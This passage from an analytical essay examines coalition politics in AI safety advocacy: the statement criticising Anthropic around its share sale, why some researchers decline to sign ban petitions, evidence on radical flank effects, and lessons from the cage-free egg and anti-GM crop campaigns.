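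This vagueness made the coalition possible. If the organisers had called for an international halt, they would have lost Verdon and Hotz. If they had called for licensed auditors, they would probably have lost the same two signers and annoyed some abolitionists. Because they asked for nothing, many people who don't fear extinction signed, which makes it hard for opponents to dismiss the list as the work of people who do. The list also got press attention during one of the most heavily covered weeks in Anthropic's history.

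The signers' coalition is so broad that they have no obvious next step together. When a legislator proposes a bill, Soares will probably ask whether it goes far enough and Verdon will probably oppose it. Anthropic could not comply with the statement even if it wanted to, and nobody will be able to check in a year whether the statement succeeded. The critics of the leaked bill had a much smaller coalition, but within days they got a promise to rewrite a specific section.

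Omitting a demand can also mislead readers about what the signers want. One policymaker pointed out to a campaigner that the one-sentence statement on extinction, published in 2023, did not make clear that experts wanted countries to cooperate to prevent superintelligence. Readers could think the experts wanted more funding for their own research. The MisAnthropic Statement has a similar gap. By calling one company unsafe, it may suggest that a safe AI company exists or could exist soon, which most of its abolitionist signers deny.

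It also makes relations with people inside Anthropic harder. Many of them signed the July letter about pacing AI development, and some presumably agree with much of the criticism. Scott Alexander's 2022 warning against shaming the more careful companies applies here too, though it is weaker now that Anthropic is one of the largest companies in the world and has dropped the promise that would have tested its caution.

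The statement does not seem to have put investors off at first. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion when its first day of trading ended. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. A warning signed by 1,000 people is unlikely to have caused so large a fall, and investors had many other things to consider.

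### Anthropic's answer

In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had "sought to create a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and people first. The reply did not address the February rewrite, the lobbying or the claim about what investors had heard.

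At the stock exchange on 19 November, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He was celebrating the share sale, not replying to the signers. His answer to Nathan Calvin a month earlier had been far more detailed. A company can answer a respected critic's list of complaints one by one, but when a crowd criticizes its character, it tends to respond by describing that character differently.

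The dispute was also about who speaks for AI safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Politicians who hear mainly from Anthropic may assume that its proposals are the most that safety advocates want. A public break with Anthropic corrects that assumption even if the company changes nothing. Reformists have as much reason as abolitionists to want the correction, because Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than the one reformists supported.

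### Agreement in private

Hendrycks has accused some AI safety groups of agreeing with the statement in private but declining to sign it because they feared for their relationships or funding. He did not name the groups, so outsiders cannot check how many he meant, what they agreed with, or whether they would give the same reason.

The charge is plausible. Evaluators can examine unreleased models only with a company's permission, and researchers have friends and former colleagues at Anthropic. Money also connects the safety community to the company. Anthropic gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth about $50 billion if the company is worth $1 trillion. Even a tiny part of that would exceed the budget of most safety groups. Many employees who share the community's worries have also become rich. A director who hopes for a grant from any of these donors has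 a reason to stay quiet, even without a threat.

Still, a group might have more innocent reasons not to sign. It might agree that Anthropic has behaved badly but think it wrong to single out the company with the best record in the index. It might object to the word "quietly", or to joining accelerationists in an attack on regulation. It might also think that its access does more good than its signature would. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress, which embarrassed the company, depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A group that fears losing such cooperation is still afraid for a relationship, but METR's relationship with Anthropic produces information that both camps use.

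An anonymous survey would help separate these explanations by asking safety organisations whether they agreed with the statement, whether they signed, and why. Anonymity would matter to some organisations, as it did to many of the employees who signed the July letter.

### Why people who want a ban don't sign for one

The same problem came up in 2025, when campaigners privately circulated a one-sentence call to ban superintelligence among people who had done technical research on AI safety, mostly outside the frontier companies. Some declined to sign even though they agreed with it. The campaigners mainly wanted to show the public that many experts favour a ban, which most people don't know, and each refusal from someone who agreed made that harder.

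Many researchers refused to sign because of the wording. They found a term ambiguous, wanted the text to mention their own main concern, or preferred a more careful formulation. The campaigners answered that almost everyone has a favourite wording that few others share, and that signers can publish caveats separately. Changing the text to suit one person would also mean asking all existing signers whether they still agreed. The campaigners did accept that somebody who thinks a statement misrepresents their views has a good reason not to sign.

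One reader thought the campaigners had caused the problem by writing a statement first and asking for signatures afterwards. The reader advised them to ask the most important researchers what they would sign, and then to write something that met their conditions. Scientific bodies often draft position statements this way, and the reader thought the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had probably done so too. Drafting this way would produce more signatures but usually a weaker demand, because the text has to satisfy the most cautious person whose name the organisers want.

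Other researchers refused because they would not support a permanent ban or wanted the text to state how the ban would end. The campaigners replied that no ban is permanent, since later governments can lift it, and that they wanted something about as hard to overturn as the bans on human cloning or on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They expected a scientific consensus and public support to lead to its repeal. They conceded that the ban might last long after superintelligence became safe, as critics believe has happened with restrictions on nuclear power. A reader suggested writing "ban or pause", since some people do want a permanent ban. That seems a small change that would remove an ambiguity.

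Some researchers objected that policy lay outside their expertise. This is a reasonable worry, since a researcher can understand how a model works without knowing how long a treaty will last. Campaigners replied that researchers can judge whether the technical danger justifies preventing superintelligence for now, and leave the timing and design of the ban to others. This reply is convincing if the statement they sign stays close to the technical judgement. It is less convincing if the statement supports a law that would also regulate chips, research and trade, because researchers who sign it lend their scientific reputation to political choices they may not have studied.

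The most strategic objection was that the safety community has limited political capital and should save it for a crisis. The campaigners agreed that governments often change course only after a crisis, but argued that such changes need preparation, because officials act on ideas that are already familiar and respectable. They still found the 2023 extinction statement useful in conversation two years later. Company employees produced their letter quickly after the Hugging Face break-in, which partly supports the campaigners' argument, but the mockery that followed the 2023 pause letter shows that early statements can have drawbacks.

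Finally, some people didn't want to stand out, so whether they signed depended on how many others already had. Small differences can then decide the outcome. Suppose 100 researchers support a ban. Ten will sign whatever happens, 30 will sign once there are ten names, and 60 will sign once there are 40. All 100 sign. But if one of the first ten drops out, the list stops at nine, and an outsider will conclude that almost nobody in the field wants a ban.

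The campaigners suggested solving this with conditional promises. Each researcher privately tells the organisers how many other names they need to see, and the organisers publish the list only when it meets everyone's condition. In the example, 99 names would then appear together even without the tenth willing volunteer. This would help people who fear standing alone, but not a group that fears losing a grant or its access to a company, because the company can read the list however long it is.

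### How radicals affect support for moderates

The two camps influence how people see each other even if they never sign anything together. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's more radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. Herbert Haines developed the idea in the 1980s by studying donations to American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Outside funding grew as some Black activists became more radical, and moderate organisations received most of the increase. Donors apparently found the moderates more attractive by comparison. A similar effect would occur in AI safety if a foundation worried by PauseAI's demands gave more money to a think tank that proposes audits.

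Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments, published in 2022, with 2,772 participants in total. One was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the second group's aims and methods were, but kept the description of the moderate group the same. When the second group used radical methods, such as property destruction or violence, participants thought the moderate group was less radical, identified with it more, and supported it more.

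In the experiments, a radical aim did not make moderates look more reasonable when the methods were ordinary. MIRI's demand for a halt is radical, but it pursues that aim by writing books and meeting politicians. If the experiments apply to AI, its demand does not have this effect for reformists. Groups that block doors, such as Stop AI, might have it, but most abolitionists don't want to adopt their methods.

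Markus Ostarek, Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Ozden looked for the effect outside an experiment in a study published in 2024. They surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

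The 2.6-point increase is small, and could easily have been chance if the researchers had interviewed two separate samples of that size. Interviewing the same people twice made the estimate more precise, and the link with awareness is better evidence than the overall rise. But there was no comparison group that hadn't heard about the protests, and the United Nations climate conference was taking place at the same time, so people who followed the news more closely heard more about climate change in general. Simpson also worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

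Research on whole movements is less encouraging. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics reduced public support for the movements that used them. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza used a survey that was under way when riots broke out in Barcelona in May 2016. Comparing people interviewed before and after the riots, they found that support for the 15-M protest movement, which had begun with mass demonstrations against austerity, fell by about 12 percentage points. Committed supporters hardly changed their minds, so the loss came mainly from people the movement still needed to win over.

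These results are consistent with the others. Radical methods can lower support for a movement and for the people who use them, while raising support for a separate group that clearly rejects those methods. A moderate group benefits only if people can tell it apart from the radical one. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for half a century when Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway. Few voters could explain how METR differs from PauseAI, so a protest that alarms voters may damage both organisations.

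There are other reasons to doubt that the findings apply to AI. The studies measure what ordinary people think of organisations, whereas AI reformists mostly need to persuade company staff and legislators. An executive who already knows the difference between an audit and a halt does not need protesters to explain it. The participants also answered immediately after reading a description, and nobody knows whether the effect would last until a vote. In AI, the same people often belong to both wings. Krueger, for example, grades companies and also calls for a moratorium. This lets opponents describe the moderate request as a first step towards the radical one, sometimes correctly.

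The evidence from AI itself is little more than remarks like Vie McCoy's about the employees' letter. A proper test would show some legislators only a reform proposal and others the same proposal alongside a demand for a halt, then compare how willing each group was to support the reform.

### Cage-free eggs

Animal advocates have campaigned for reforms while opposing the industry itself, which AI abolitionists rarely do on purpose. Mercy For Animals, for example, wants to end the exploitation of animals for food, but along with The Humane League and others, it spent much of the 2010s persuading food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

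In a typical campaign, activists asked a company for a written promise with a deadline. If it refused, they published footage from egg farms, protested at its offices and contacted its customers until it agreed, then moved on to a competitor. In 2015, McDonald's promised to switch its American restaurants to cage-free eggs within ten years, and many other companies made similar promises over the next year. McDonald's finished the switch early. The share of American laying hens that were cage-free rose from around 6% in 2015 to about 40% in 2024.

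Companies will negotiate with people who want to abolish their industry, and those people can win reforms. The campaigners' private hopes mattered less than whether their request was specific and easy enough to grant. PauseAI took the same approach when it complained that Google DeepMind had broken its testing promises.

The cage-free campaigns also give AI reformists two reasons for caution. Many companies missed or delayed their 2025 deadlines, and Walmart had admitted years earlier that it would probably miss its own. Buying cage-free eggs adds a little to a restaurant's costs, while pausing a frontier model can lose a company its lead, so AI companies have much stronger reasons to abandon their promises. The reforms also have not clearly brought abolition closer, since Americans ate more meat per person in 2024 than in 2015.

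The consumption figures are consistent with Gary Francione's theory that welfare reforms reassure the public, but changes in prices, incomes and fashion could also explain them. But in 2011 the agricultural economists Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk reported that when American media paid more attention to the welfare of farm animals, people bought slightly less pork and poultry and spent the money on food other than meat. The reduction was small, but if publicity about welfare had mainly reassured people, purchases should not have fallen. The equivalent claim about AI is that people who hear about a company's safety tests become less willing to restrict it, and nobody has published a good test of that.

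### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops came much closer to halting the technology. In the late 1990s Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, small farmers and consumer groups opposed the crops, which American companies had begun exporting to Europe. Some activists pulled up plants in test fields. In 2000 an English jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage after they had destroyed part of a trial maize crop.

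British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own products in 1998 and 1999. At about the same time, European governments stopped approving new GM crops until 2004, although no treaty or law had declared a halt. The European Union then introduced strict rules requiring food companies to label GM ingredients. Approvals resumed, but European farmers still grow very little GM food, and most supermarkets sell hardly any products with the label.

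The coalition worked even though some members wanted a ban and others only wanted labels so that shoppers could choose. Shops did not want to stock labelled products, so the labelling rule had much of the effect of a ban. A modest-sounding reform can therefore achieve much of what abolitionists want when customers are ready to refuse the product. A label is unlikely to have that effect on AI, which more than a billion people already use, often because they like it.

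The campaign benefited from unusual circumstances. In 1996 the British government had admitted, after years of official assurances, that people were probably dying from eating beef infected with mad cow disease, so the public had little faith in regulators who called a new food safe. European shoppers also gave up very little by rejecting GM crops, since the savings went mainly to farmers and seed companies. A halt to frontier AI would mean giving up better medicine and cheaper services as well as profits.

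Europe's refusal also didn't stop farmers in the Americas from expanding GM production. European livestock ate imported GM soya, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against Europe's delays in approving GM products, after complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina. This was still a victory for people who only wanted GM crops out of European fields, but a halt to AI development that left other countries free to continue would be nearly worthless to people who think a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

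Many scientists also never forgave the campaigners against GM crops. The main scientific academies concluded that approved GM foods were no more dangerous than ordinary ones, and researchers still cite the episode as a case of activists frightening the public away from a useful technology. Abolitionists in AI have much better scientific support, including from some of the field's founders and from staff at the companies themselves. But they need machine-learning researchers to work on alignment and to inspect whatever a treaty allows, whereas the campaign against GM crops never depended on plant scientists' help.
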